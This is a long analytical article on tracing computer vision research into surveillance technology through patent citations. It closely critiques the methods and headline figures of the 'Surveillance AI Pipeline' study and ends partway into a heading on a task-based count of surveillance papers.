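# Tracing academic machine learning research into surveillance technology

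## How research reaches surveillance, and how the route is recorded

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Researchers at universities and technology companies publish its methods openly, often with the code and training images, so others can build on them. Some use them to make surveillance equipment, such as cameras that count the people in a square, recognise a face at a door, or pick out the same person in footage from two streets. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much of the field's published work is used in surveillance by counting the patents that cite vision papers, the papers that take on surveillance tasks, and the later uses of particular face datasets.

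Researchers define surveillance differently. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a study of computer vision papers and the patents that cite them, defines it broadly as gathering, extracting or attending to data connected to other people, whether individuals or groups. This definition covers a police face search and may also cover a shop's count of people walking past its window. Other researchers use much narrower definitions, so comparing percentages from different studies means little unless each study's definition is given.

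No single archive covers the whole route from a research paper to an installed camera. Different organizations document different parts of it for their own purposes, and some parts leave no public record.

### One method, step by step

Publication is the most fully recorded step on the route from research to surveillance. For example, a university group might design a better pedestrian detector, a program that draws a box around each person in a video frame, and present it at a conference. The proceedings record the paper's date, its authors and their employers, and citation indexes such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, list the later papers that cite it.

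The group collected pictures of street scenes and marked the people in them by hand to train and test the detector. If it releases the pictures with a rule for scoring results, they become a benchmark that other researchers can use to compare their own detectors. Every paper that reports a score on the benchmark is a record of its use. If a company downloads the pictures and publishes nothing, the most it leaves behind is an entry in a server log.

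The group also posts its code, probably on GitHub, where programmers share and copy software. The index Papers With Code linked papers to such repositories. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) used it to measure how quickly 1,747 papers on fairness, privacy, explainability and related subjects reached repositories and patents. They took about one year to reach a repository and up to eight to reach a patent. However, repositories give an incomplete record of who uses the code, because GitHub shows copies that users make on the site but not copies on a company's own machines.

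Some years later, a camera maker builds the detector into a system that alerts a guard when somebody walks into a car park at night, and applies for a patent. Marx and Fuegi (2019) point out in *Reliance on Science in Patenting* that firms need not disclose where their innovations came from unless they patent them. The published patent names its owner and inventors, describes the system, and lists earlier patents and papers, but it does not require anyone to build the system.

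The camera's brochure and manual may advertise "person detection", but the manufacturer has no reason to name a conference paper in them. If a city buys the camera, the tender and the contract may become public, whereas a shopping centre keeps the invoice in its own files. Anyone who traces the detector forward therefore finds good records as far as the patent and mostly incomplete records after that, which is a large part of why researchers have relied so heavily on patents.

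A few famous inventions outside surveillance can be traced all the way from research to a product. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe one of them, the multitouch screen, in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*. In 1985 Lee, Buxton and Smith described a tablet that could sense several fingers at once, and it took 22 years for multitouch to become a product. An Apple patent on touch interfaces lists the 1985 paper among its references. Patents have cited that paper 708 times, while other papers have cited it only 231 times. The US patent office did not issue the Apple patent until August 2012, about five years after the product, so the steps need not follow the order in the pedestrian example. The citation alone would not have provided this history, which is known partly because Bill Buxton, one of the tablet's inventors, later wrote it down.

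### Why patents cite papers, and who adds the citations

A patent protects only what is new, so the application has to distinguish the invention from prior art, which is what people already knew. Prior art includes journal articles and conference papers as well as earlier patents. In the United States, applicants must disclose all the information they know of that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent, but they don't have to search for more. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* that a breach of this "duty of candor" can make the patent unenforceable.

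The penalty gives applicants a reason to list too many references, and so does the law's presumption that a patent is valid over the references on its front page. One examiner told Marx and Fuegi that some firms routinely submit hundreds, sometimes thousands, of non-patent references. To test the effect, Rose and colleagues compared the language of patents with the language of the papers they cite. They found a looser match where applicants have a duty to disclose prior art, as in the United States and Israel. In the other major patent systems, the examiner is responsible for finding prior art.

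A patent's references may come from inventors, attorneys or examiners. Marx and Fuegi interviewed two patent attorneys and two examiners about who supplies which references. Attorneys assemble the list of earlier patents, though they sometimes borrow references to papers from related applications. Inventors rarely know the earlier patents but supply most of the references to papers. Examiners know the patent literature best and contribute as much as 40% of the references to other patents. From 2006 onward, however, examiners supplied only 4.9% of the references to papers, while applicants supplied 94.9%. The applicants' true share may be slightly higher, because the patent office can label a reference as the examiner's when the applicant had listed it first.

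The inventor's side, rather than the patent examiner, usually supplies the papers cited in a patent, which makes these citations fairly useful for tracing research. They don't show whether the inventor read a paper before making the invention or found it while writing the application.

The location of a reference in the patent helps somewhat with that. Besides the list on the front page, inventors mention papers in the body of the patent, often to explain how something works without going into detail. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, extracted these mentions too, and found that they had dropped from 80% of all references to papers to less than 40% over a few decades. They conclude that studies using only the front page understate the tie between academic science and commercial invention. Cao and colleagues treat a mention in the body as the stronger sign that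 the inventor drew on the work. In their field, human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), patents cite 20.1% of the papers from four leading venues, but only 4.1% in the body text.

### Matching 36 million references to papers

A reference on the front page of a patent is a line of text with no fixed format. Marx and Fuegi collected 36,020,060 such lines from US patents of 1947 to 2018, leaving out references to other patents. Many do not cite research. Of ten they drew at random, six referred to scientific articles; the other four referred to brochures or manuals, a patent application, and an action by the patent office. The lines that cite papers abbreviate the journal, cut the title short or get the name wrong. The Apple patent on touch interfaces misspells the researcher Ken Hinckley's name as "Kinkley" and dates the 1985 tablet paper to 2000.

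Marx and Fuegi wanted to link each line to an entry in the Microsoft Academic Graph, an open catalogue of more than 160 million papers. Comparing every line with every paper would take quadrillions of comparisons, so their program splits the lines into millions of small subsets, which many computers can process at the same time. Within each subset, it first runs a loose comparison that takes little computation and yields many candidate pairs. It then checks each candidate closely on details such as author, title, year, volume and page, and assigns a confidence score from 1 to 10. Hardly any links with a score of 1 or 2 were correct, so Marx and Fuegi released only the 16,715,523 links that scored 3 or more, which connect 1,479,338 patents to 3,937,792 papers.

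The program is known to miss some references, including any whose year is wrong by more than one. It would therefore miss the Apple patent's reference to the tablet paper, because the year in that reference is off by fifteen.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a program of this kind performs.

- Precision = correct links found ÷ all links found
- Recall = correct links found ÷ all true links

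Precision falls when the program reports links that do not exist, and recall falls when it misses links that do. A stricter program usually has higher precision but lower recall.

To measure precision, Marx and Fuegi had an assistant check 100 randomly chosen links by hand at each confidence score. To measure recall, they had assistants build an answer key, which they did not look at themselves so that they could not tune the program to it. The assistants started from 1,000 random lines, judged 546 to be references to science, and found 501 of those papers in the catalogue. When all links with a score of 3 or more were included, recall was 93.01% and precision was 98.76%. When only links with a score of 10 were included, the hand-checked links had no errors, but recall fell to 84.63%.

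Kalluri and colleagues took their links from this line of work and report over 99% precision and 78% recall. They mention a manual verification without saying who did it or on what sample, and 78% is lower than any recall figure in Marx and Fuegi's 2019 test. A different denominator might explain the difference. In the 2019 test, the strictest setting found 424 of the 501 references in the answer key, a recall of 84.63%. Measured against all 546 scientific references, including the 45 whose papers the catalogue lacked, recall would be 78%, though the match could be coincidence.

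Suppose the program reports 1,000 links between vision papers and patents. At 99% precision, about 990 are right and 10 are wrong. Those 990 are 78% of the true links, so the true total is about 1,270 (990 ÷ 0.78). The program has missed about 280 links, and its count is about a fifth too low.

Missed citations affect a count of papers less. A paper with three patent citations disappears from the data only if the program misses all three. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 1%, compared with 22% for a paper with a single citation. They are probably not independent, because attorneys who copy references from an earlier application presumably copy the misspellings too. The share of cited papers that appear in surveillance patents changes only if the missed links differ in kind from the ones the program found, and neither precision nor recall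 measures whether they do.

Both numbers concern only whether this patent cites this paper. Finding out whether the paper contributed anything requires asking the inventor.

### What inventors say about their references

Nagaoka and Yamauchi (2015), in *The Use of Science for Inventions and its Identification*, asked the inventors of 843 inventions with patent applications in both Japan and Europe whether each invention had depended on scientific literature. They showed the inventors the references from the application only afterwards, so that the list could not prompt the answer. An important scientific source existed for 185 of the inventions. Only 32 of those 185 applications, or 17%, cited it in a form that the researchers could identify. Another 36 cited literature that might or might not have been the source; including them raises the share to 37%. Papers that were essential to the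 inventor's idea were cited no more often than papers that had only saved time.

Tracing in the other direction works no better. Of the 843 applications, 176 cited any literature. In 82% of those, none of the cited works matched an important source. The figure falls to 61% if doubtful cases count as matches.

Applications that cited literature were still about twice as likely to have an important scientific source as those that cited none. Of the 176 that cited literature, 68 (39%) had such a source, compared with 117 (18%) of the 667 that cited none. References are therefore a useful signal across thousands of patents, but only weak evidence about any single patent.

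It is unclear how far the Japanese results apply to American patents. Japanese inventors cite sparingly. The applications in information technology averaged 0.3 references to literature, compared with 14.8 in biotechnology. The American duty of candor produces longer lists of references, so American patents probably omit fewer of the real sources and include more irrelevant ones.

Cao and colleagues are more confident in the method. They cite interviews in which 36 inventors rated 44% of the scientific references in their patents as important or very important and another 34% as background, leaving 22% as neither. They also cite the Japanese survey as support for the method. They concede "possible errors of over- and under-inclusion", but that phrase understates an omission rate of 63% to 83%.

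A patent's reference to a vision paper is thus good evidence that somebody involved in the application knew of the paper. In perhaps a fifth to a half of cases, on these figures, the inventor also relied on it. The reference is never evidence that anyone built, sold or installed the system. Cao and colleagues quote an estimate that 97% of patents never earn back the cost of filing them. They also warn against assuming that research went unused because there is no patent, since start-ups launch software without patenting it and open-source code can spread through an industry without a patent.

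### How often patents cite research, and how late

Any claim that patents draw heavily on vision research needs a base rate for comparison, and Cao and colleagues supply one. They used Marx and Fuegi's links between patents and papers to count how many of 23,432 items from the four leading venues in human-computer interaction between 1980 and 2018 had been cited by at least one US patent. They did the same for the main conferences in three neighbouring fields and collected rates for other sciences from earlier work.

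| Papers | Share cited in patents | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (CVPR, ECCV, ICCV) | 25% | 10 years |
| Human-computer interaction (CHI, CSCW, UIST, UbiComp) | 20.1% | 10.5 years |
| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 11% | 13 years |
| General AI (AAAI, IJCAI) | 5% | 17 years |
| Prominent journals, several sciences | 9.7% | not given |
| Biomedicine | 7.7% | not given |
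| All science | 1.5% | 14.4 years |

A quarter of papers at the top vision conferences had been cited by a patent by the end of the period the data covers. That is the highest share in the comparison and nearly 17 times the rate for science as a whole. The gap between vision and human-computer interaction is less certain, because the count for human-computer interaction includes posters and extended abstracts, which probably lower its share.

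Patent citation rates also vary widely by conference and institution. Patents have cited 60% to 80% of the papers from UIST, a conference on new interfaces, over a twenty-year period. They have cited 65.1% of the papers from Xerox and 35.5% of those from Microsoft, compared with 26.9% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15.3% for the University of California. Patents mostly cite work that other researchers also found useful. Papers with patent citations average 117.1 academic citations, compared with 27.9 for papers without them.

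For language processing, there is a more recent count. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, found 20,218 links from US patents to a set of 21,104 papers that the three language conferences published between 1979 and 2024. Zhang does not report what share of the papers had any patent citation, but another figure in the study implies that it is at most about 18%. Of the papers that patents cite, 5.46% belong to the top 1% by academic citations. That top 1% is about 211 papers, so patents can have cited no more than 211 ÷ 0.0546, or roughly 3,860 papers. The older rate of 11% is well below that limit. The 25% figure for computer vision still comes from data that end before 2019.

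The lag between a paper and the patents that cite it depends on how it is measured. Cao and colleagues measured back from each patent to the papers it cites and found a mean lag of 10.5 years in human-computer interaction, with a standard deviation of 6.8. They describe the end point as the patent's issue date in one place and its filing date in another, and these can be years apart. They also measured forward from each paper to the first patent that cites it and got 7.5 years. That figure is too low because it excludes papers whose first patent citation is still to come; for papers from before 2000, the lag was 10.4 years. Rose and colleagues found a median of 8 years in a sample of European patents.

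The lag also depends on who is citing. Applicants' references were 11.8 years old on average, and examiners' were 6. By 2018, inventors who cited their own papers did so within about six years, while everyone else took more than fourteen.

A patent count at any given date undercounts recent research because citations take years to accumulate. The average lag in computer vision is ten years, so patents would typically cite a pedestrian detector from 2016 around 2026. A data set of patents that ends in 2020 would include about half of the eventual patent citations to papers from 2010, and very few of those to papers from 2018.

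## Thirty years of computer vision papers and the patents that cite them

Kalluri and colleagues collected the patents that cite thirty years of papers from the leading computer vision conference and estimated how many of those patents enable surveillance. They found that 71% of the papers cited by any patent were cited by at least one surveillance patent. They released the study as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature* published a revised version in June 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

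The 71% is a share of a much smaller group of papers than it appears to be, and a patent counts as a "surveillance patent" if it contains at least one word from a list. The team also read 200 documents closely, which gives better evidence of what the papers and patents are about.

### Which papers the 71% describes

The papers come from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which Kalluri and colleagues chose as the field's longest-running and by far most influential conference. It ranks among the top five publications across all disciplines, alongside *Nature* and *Science*, by h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a venue's recent papers. The team took more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 and used Marx and Fuegi's links to find more than 23,000 patents that cite them, which they call downstream patents.

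Most of the papers are not cited by any patent. Patents cite 664 of the papers from the 1990s and 2,327 of those from 2010 to 2017. For most of the years between, the preprint reports more than 200 cited papers a year. With a few hundred more from 2018 onwards, the total is roughly 5,000, or about a quarter of the corpus. This agrees with the 25% that Cao and colleagues found for the main vision conferences. The 71% is a share of these cited papers, and amounts to a little under a fifth of the whole corpus.

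Journalists and press offices have tended to omit that the study's surveillance figures cover only papers cited in patents. 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* opens with the statement that "the vast majority of computer vision research" leads to technology that surveils people. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reprints the *Nature* press release, adds in its headline that most of the research "is for spying on people". The patent count supports neither statement, because about three-quarters of the papers have no patent citation on record. Those papers may have reached surveillance equipment by other routes, but a study of patents cannot detect that. The Scimex headline also presents a possible use of the research as its purpose.

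### Reading two hundred documents

For the close reading, Kalluri and colleagues randomly selected ten pairs for each year from 2010 to 2020, each a CVPR paper and a patent that cites it. Eleven years would give 110 pairs, but they report 100, so one year presumably contributed none. The six annotators included published computer vision researchers and people from outside the field. They read the documents line by line, including the figures, and noted what kind of data each technology handles.

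The researchers developed most of their categories as they read. They fixed two in advance to make sure they noticed any technology that did not lend itself to surveillance. One was for documents that deal only with non-human data, and the other was for documents describing technology that leaves people in control of all the data about them.

The categories of human data are nested. Body parts fall within bodies, bodies within the spaces that people use, and those spaces within "socially salient" data, which covers traces of people's identity, tastes, status or whereabouts. Each document counts under the innermost category that applies, so a face recognition patent counts under body parts rather than bodies or spaces.

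| Data that the document targets | Papers | Patents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human data | 90% | 86% | all the rows below except the last |
| Bodies or body parts | 71% | 65% | detecting pedestrians, counting shoppers |
| Body parts only | 38% | 25% | recognising faces, reading fingerprints |
| Spaces that people use | 16% | 18% | analysing scenes of homes, offices or roads |
| Other socially salient data | under 10% | under 10% | finding a garment from a sketch of it |
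| Non-human data only | 0% | 1% | identifying plants |

The totals in the table come from the second version of the preprint, and the finer divisions come from the first. The totals changed by at most three percentage points between versions. Roughly a tenth of the documents are missing from the table. These refer only to "images", "objects" or something equally general, and Kalluri and colleagues left their data type unspecified.

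Whether all this human data counts as surveillance depends on the definition. Kalluri and colleagues use a broad one from the sociologist Gary T. Marx, under which whoever gathers the data need not be powerful, keep the data, or have any particular purpose. It therefore covers a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room and a car that brakes for a pedestrian.

Luca Soldaini, one of the study's authors, defended the inclusion of cars in an interview with 404 Media. Soldaini said that self-driving cars collect images of pedestrians and passengers who have not consented, and that police have asked for such footage as evidence. This is a good argument for including cars that store video, but it applies less well to a detector that triggers the brakes and discards the frame, and the definition does not distinguish between the two.

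The 90% figure is therefore best read as showing that vision research cited by patents is overwhelmingly about people and their surroundings. The narrower figures for bodies, 71% of papers and 65% of patents, are closer to what most readers would call surveillance, though they still include the braking car.

Kalluri and colleagues also sorted the documents by what happens to the data and what it is used for. Some documents only model or categorise people, with no stated purpose. Others aim at what the team calls soft influence, such as targeted advertising or personal recommendations. In a third group, labelled hard control, an institution uses the data to exercise power over people; one patent proposes automated patrols of the borders between the United States and its neighbours. The team found hard control, the category closest to surveillance in the everyday sense, more often in patents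 than in papers. However, they published percentages only for the type of data, because papers and patents discuss use and transfer less consistently.

None of the 200 documents fell into the category for data that stays entirely with the person it describes. This is only weak evidence against the field, because the papers rarely mention storage or transfer and the team put documents that didn't mention either under "unspecified". It does show that no document in the sample presented local processing as a benefit.

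With 100 papers and 100 patents, chance alone gives the figures for human data a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points either way, and those for bodies about 9. Kalluri and colleagues estimated this error by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the original one, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the results vary. Bootstrapping does not test whether the annotators labelled the documents correctly. More than one person annotated the first fifty papers and patents, and the team settled the categories through long discussion. They report reaching unanimous agreement, but not how often two people working separately chose the same label.

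The sample also contains only papers from 2010 onwards that patents cite, but later writers have generalised from it. *You Still See Me* (2024), a paper on data protection and AI surveillance, cites the study as showing that the "vast majority" of computer vision research explicitly focuses on people's body parts and movements. That claim is based on 71 out of 100 papers, all with patent citations.

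### People as "objects"

The annotators noticed that papers and patents often use the word "object" for people. One paper defines "objects" to include human body parts as well as the things that people handle. Another, on a surveillance system that detects vehicles, animals and people, refers to all of them as moving objects. A patent mentions "objects such as people and vehicles".

Other documents omit the explanation. One paper presents a better way to classify objects and never mentions humans in its text, but the labels in its first figure, set in 3-point type, include "person" and "person sitting". Another describes a method for finding the most noticeable region of an image. Neither its text nor its figures refer to people, and the annotators learned only from its datasets that the regions included pedestrians on a pavement.

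Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues say that using the word "object" to include humans is obfuscation. Myra Cheng, a co-author, told 404 Media that the word makes it easier for researchers to separate a method from its consequences for people. Kalluri said in the same interview that the usage was deliberate, and that patent lawyers had worked to establish "object" as a term that includes humans.

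Researchers may write "object" for a more innocent reason, which is that their methods work on more than people. "Object detection" is the field's ordinary name for drawing a box around anything in a picture and labelling it, and the same program often finds people, dogs and bicycles. The preprint quotes examples of the usage but does not count how often it occurs, so it is hard to judge how many authors avoided the word "person" and how many had no reason to use it.

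Whatever its motive, this usage is a good reason to think that keyword searches undercount research on people. Searching the text of papers for words about people will miss the paper with the tiny labels.

Kalluri and colleagues go further and argue that surveillance is a potential application of "virtually all" computer vision papers, because the field's "objects" include humans. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what somebody could do with the research. If every method that could be applied to a person counted as surveillance, the share would be close to 100% in every decade and at every university, and so would reveal no differences between them.

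When the *Nature* version of the study appeared, Trinity College Dublin, where senior author Abeba Birhane works, reported that CVPR papers had moved from generic topics in the 1990s towards people and their behaviour in the 2010s, and that jargon increasingly hid the surveillance. Both findings can be true only if researchers began to write about people more openly in some papers and disguise them more in others. The shift in topics is also evidence on whether surveillance research grew, since it comes from the papers themselves and does not depend on patents.

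### Fifty-seven words

Because six people could not read 23,000 patents, Kalluri and colleagues compiled a list of words that had indicated human data during the close reading, then used a program to search the abstract and body of every patent for them. The final list has 57 entries, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Words on the list |
|---|---|
| Bodies | face, facial, facial recognition, hand, iris, irises, limb, torso, reidentification |
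| People | man, woman, male, female, kid, youth, underage, friend, citizen |
| Identity | gender, sex, sexuality, transgender, nonbinary, ethnicity, caste, disability |
| Places and movement | street, office, apartment, airport, baggage, pedestrian, foot traffic, license plate, geolocation |
| Crime and prison | crime, criminal, felon, convict, fraud, prison, prisoner, jail, penitentiary |
| War and security | military, army, enemy, combat, defense, security, surveil, surveillance |
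| Commerce | advertisement, ad, purchase, recommend, social network |

("Reidentification" means recognising the same person again in images from another camera or another time.)

A patent counts as a surveillance patent if any of these words appears anywhere in its text. A paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cites it. The 71% figure is based on the more than 11,000 surveillance patents the program found.

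Some of the words are poor evidence of surveillance. "Hand" occurs in "on the other hand", "face" can mean one side of a cube, and "male" and "female" can describe the two halves of a plug. A patent on medical scans may "recommend" a setting, and "security" may refer to a password. To check for this problem, Kalluri and colleagues read ten patents containing each candidate word and dropped the word if it proved unreliable. They dropped "store", for example, because it usually meant storing data.

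Ten patents are too few to catch most of the errors. A word that misleads in one patent out of ten would still show no errors in a check of ten patents about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Small error rates also add up over a long list. If each of the 57 words had an independent 1% chance of appearing in an irrelevant sense in a patent that had nothing to do with people, about 44% of such patents would contain at least one of the words and count as surveillance.

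The program flagged 11,000 of 23,000 patents, or 48%, whereas the annotators found human data in 86% of the patents they read, and bodies or body parts in 65%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from the period, since the annotators read only patents that cite papers from 2010 onwards and the program also covered those that cite older papers. The program's word list is another likely cause. It lacks "person", "people", "human", "body", "eye" and "fingerprint". It contains both "iris" and "irises", which suggests that the program did not find plurals automatically, so a patent about "faces" or "pedestrians" might not count unless the singular also appeared. For some patents, which Kalluri and colleagues describe as a small number, the program could read only the abstract.

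If the 86% figure holds for all the patents, and every flagged patent concerns human data, the list finds 48 of every 86 such patents, a recall of 56%. Recall is lower if some flagged patents are false alarms, but nobody has published the list's precision.

### One patent is enough

Although the program flagged only 48% of the patents, 71% of the papers count as used in surveillance. The reason is the rule that a single flagged patent is enough. If each citing patent had a 48% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others, a paper's chance of counting would rise quickly with the number of patents that cite it:

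| Patents citing the paper | Chance that at least one contains a listed word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 96% |

The average cited paper has between four and five citing patents (23,000 divided by about 5,000), or more where one patent cites several CVPR papers. A few famous papers probably raise that average a lot, so a typical paper has fewer. Patents that cite the same paper are often alike, particularly when a company files several versions of one invention, so the real increase is slower than in the table. Still, a paper that many patents cite is likely to count as surveillance research whatever its subject, because it has more chances to. If a hundred patents cited a general method for matching points between two images, and only one cited a specialised method for following people through a crowd, the general method would score higher.

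The single-patent rule and the words with several meanings both raise the 71%, while the missing words lower it. Which effect is stronger depends on what the figure is meant to measure. As the share of cited papers with at least one downstream patent about human data, 71% is probably too low. The annotators found such data in 86% of patents, so the share should be near 86% even among papers with a single citing patent, and higher among the rest. The figure is probably also too low for patents about bodies, though this is less certain.

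The figure could be much too high as a measure of systems that a police force, an army or an employer would use to watch people. If a stricter reader accepted only one patent in ten as surveillance, a paper with two citing patents would have a 19% chance of counting, compared with 73% in the table. One in ten is an invented figure. The true proportion is unknown because Kalluri and colleagues did not publish a count of hard control. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, classified papers by the tasks they take on and found a far lower share.

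There is also no comparison group. Patents are long, and many in other branches of software probably mention a street, a purchase or a security feature. The 48% for vision would be unremarkable if 40% of the patents that cite research on databases also contained a listed word, but it would stand out if only 10% did.

### The fivefold rise

Kalluri and colleagues report that the number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Both decades include eight conferences, because CVPR did not take place in 1990 or 1995, and the team left out 2018 and 2019 because too little time had passed for patents to cite those papers.

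| | 1990s | 2010s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that patents cite | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 times |
| Share with a surveillance patent | 50% | 79% | 1.6 times |
| Papers with a surveillance patent | about 332 | about 1,838 | 5.5 times |

(The preprint gives 335 for the 1990s and "more than 1,800" for the 2010s; the small difference from the table comes from rounding the percentages.)

The fivefold rise in papers with surveillance patents came more from growth in the number of cited papers than from growth in the surveillance share. If the share had stayed at 50%, the 2010s would have produced about 1,164 papers with surveillance patents, 3.5 times as many as the 1990s. If the number of cited papers had stayed at 664 and the share had still risen to 79%, the 2010s would have produced about 525, or 1.6 times as many. Most of the rise therefore reflects the growth of computer vision and of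 the industry that patents it. CVPR accepted many more papers a year in the 2010s, and patents for other uses, such as plant identification, could have multiplied at a similar rate.

Growth of either kind matters to anyone worried about the total amount of surveillance technology. Only the change from 50% to 79% is relevant to the claim that the field has turned towards surveillance, and several features of the method could have affected that change.

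Longer patents would exaggerate the change, because a longer text has more chances to contain one of the 57 words, relevant or not. If every page of a patent had a 5% chance of containing a listed word in an irrelevant sense, a ten-page patent would have a 40% chance of counting as surveillance, and a twenty-page patent 64%. Doubling the length would then raise the chance by a factor of 1.6, as large as the rise in the table. The 5% is invented, and nobody has tested the idea on these patents, but the example shows that a moderate change in how lawyers write patents could produce a trend of this size. The effect would be weaker than a comparison of the two decades suggests, because many of the patents that cite papers from the 1990s date from the 2000s or later.

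Fashions in patent writing could have a similar effect. Few inventors would have mentioned a "social network" or "geolocation" in 1996, but by 2015 a lawyer might routinely add either to a list of possible applications. Some of those mentions reflect real changes in what companies do with images, and the program can't distinguish them from the routine ones.

When the analysis began in 2022, papers from the 1990s had been collecting patent citations for more than twenty years, and papers from 2017 for only five. A paper with more citing patents has more chances to be flagged, so the older papers had an advantage, yet they still scored lower. Kalluri and colleagues assumed that a patent appears three to four years after the paper it cites, based on a study of nanotechnology and a sudden drop in cited papers from 2018 onwards. The drop is evidence only of when citations start. The average lag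 in computer vision is ten years, so patents will keep citing papers from the 2010s for a long time, and both the 2,327 and the 79% will probably grow.

The direction of the trend is therefore credible, particularly because CVPR papers also focused more on people over the same period. Its size will remain uncertain until someone corrects for the length of the patents.

### Institutions, nations and subfields

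Kalluri and colleagues examined whether the research behind surveillance patents comes from a few "rogue entities" or from the whole field. They looked at every institution, nation and subfield with papers cited by patents. For 74% of the institutions, 83% of the nations and 70% of the subfields, most of those papers were cited by surveillance patents. In the 1990s this was true of only some of the 25 institutions with the most patent-cited papers, but in the 2010s it was true of all of the top 25.

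They conclude that surveillance is a norm of the field, and the figures do rule out the possibility that only a few institutions are responsible. But the figures add little to the 71%. If surveillance patents were spread across papers at random, at a rate of 71%, an institution with one cited paper would have a 71% chance of a "majority". An institution with two papers would need both, and the chance would be 50%; with three it would be 80%. An institution with a hundred papers would be almost certain to have a majority. Across a mixture of small and large institutions, chance alone would produce a result close to 74%.

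In the count, 81% of institutions have at least half of their papers cited in surveillance patents and 74% have more than half, so 7% have exactly half. An exact half is common for an institution with two or four papers and rare for one with fifty, so many of the institutions are probably small.

Trinity College Dublin named Microsoft as the leader, followed by Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Among nations, the United States came first, then China and the United Kingdom. Trinity's statement describes the five institutions as "producing the most surveillance", but the ranking is based on papers that surveillance patents cite, not on who owns the patents. A large laboratory that publishes a lot will rank high even if its research is no closer to surveillance than anyone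 else's.

Nearly two-thirds of the surveillance patents (7,021) cite papers from the top 25 institutions. More than 7,700 cite papers with American authors, and the United States produced more of the cited papers than the next several countries combined. A patent can cite papers from several countries, so the countries' shares overlap and would add up to more than 100%.

The results for subfields are more informative because they show how general methods come to be used in surveillance. Face detection and motion detection rank high, as expected, but so do topics with no stated connection to people, such as computer graphics and background subtraction, which removes the unchanging part of a scene so that whatever moves stands out. Background subtraction is well suited to fixed security cameras. The link between computer graphics and surveillance is less obvious, and some of the subfield's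 score may come from words such as "face", which in graphics usually means one flat side of a three-dimensional model. A breakdown of the flagged words by subfield would show how much of the score comes from such words.

### How the authors defend the count

Kalluri and colleagues anticipate the objection that researchers cannot foresee how others will misuse their work. They answer that they counted uses reported in the papers and patents themselves, so the results do not depend on hidden misuse by "bad actors". The close reading supports this answer, since annotators found that the technology extracted human data in 90% of the papers, not only in the later patents. Many authors presented this as a strength.

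This answer is weaker for the list of words, because the word "office" in a patent does not show that the invention is used for surveillance. Even an explicit mention of surveillance can be weak evidence, since applicants benefit from naming many possible uses to show how widely the invention applies. One patent in the sample, for example, lists language translation, online search and personal recommendations.

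The paper also describes its findings as "only a lower bound". There are good reasons to expect undercounting. The program could not read the full text of some patents, the word "object" can conceal references to people, and the links between patents and papers miss about a fifth of the citations. But the findings are a lower bound only if nothing causes overcounting, or if the undercounting is greater. That is plausible for patents about human data in general. It has no support for surveillance in a narrower sense, where overcounting from words with several meanings and the single-patent rule could easily outweigh the omissions.

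Their third argument comes from surveillance studies, a branch of social science that draws on Michel Foucault's account of prisons. On this view, a system that makes monitoring possible already functions as surveillance, whether or not anyone is using it. People who think they might be watched become afraid and censor themselves, so a camera above a square changes behaviour even with nobody at the screen. This argument justifies counting technologies that could be used for monitoring, and it is the main reason the paper doesn't examine whether each one is actually used that way. The argument is persuasive for a camera that people can see or have heard about, but a patent that nobody turned into a product, and that the public has never read, cannot frighten people in this way.

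Jathan Sadowski, who studies the politics of technology, supported the study in a commentary that *Nature* published with it. Scimex quotes him as saying that the study's map of applications reveals "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications" by the military, the police and companies. The close reading found examples of all three, such as the border patrols and the targeted advertising. It is unclear how common each is, because the published percentages describe types of data, not types of user.

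Birhane, who urges researchers to refuse surveillance work, told Trinity College Dublin that most people assume only a small part of computer vision research is harmful, whereas the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". The evidence for "pervasive" is strong if surveillance means handling data about people, but neither the annotators nor the program measured harm.

### Checks that the code would allow

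The preprint links to the study's code, and patents are public documents. Together they would allow anyone to settle most of the doubts about the list without reading thousands of patents:

- Count how many patents each word flags on its own. If "hand", "office" and "recommend" together account for only a few hundred, their ambiguity hardly matters. If removing them reduces the 71% to 50%, it matters a great deal.
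- Pick one citing patent at random for each paper and recalculate the share. This removes the advantage of papers with many citations.
- Compare patents of similar length from different years, or search only the first few thousand words of each. If the rise from 50% to 79% survives, longer patents did not cause it.
- Run the same list on patents that cite research in other fields, such as databases or language processing, to provide the missing comparison group.
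- Check how many patents the program could search in full. If it had only the abstract for thousands of them, that alone might explain why it flagged fewer than half.

Measuring the word list's precision and recall would require reading more patents. The list's words came from the 100 patents the team has already labeled, so testing it on those would overstate its accuracy. A new sample of perhaps 200 patents, half with a listed word and half without, would give a fairer test. If the annotators also recorded who would use each system and for what purpose, the same sample would give a first estimate of how many patents involve the hard control that the original percentages leave out.

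## A narrower count: surveillance tasks in 260,000 papers

Kalluri and colleagues looked for surveillance mainly in the patents that cite a paper. Counting papers by the problem they set out to solve gives a much lower figure. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that about 14,000 of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, addressed a task relevant to watching people.

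### From 100 million publications to six tasks

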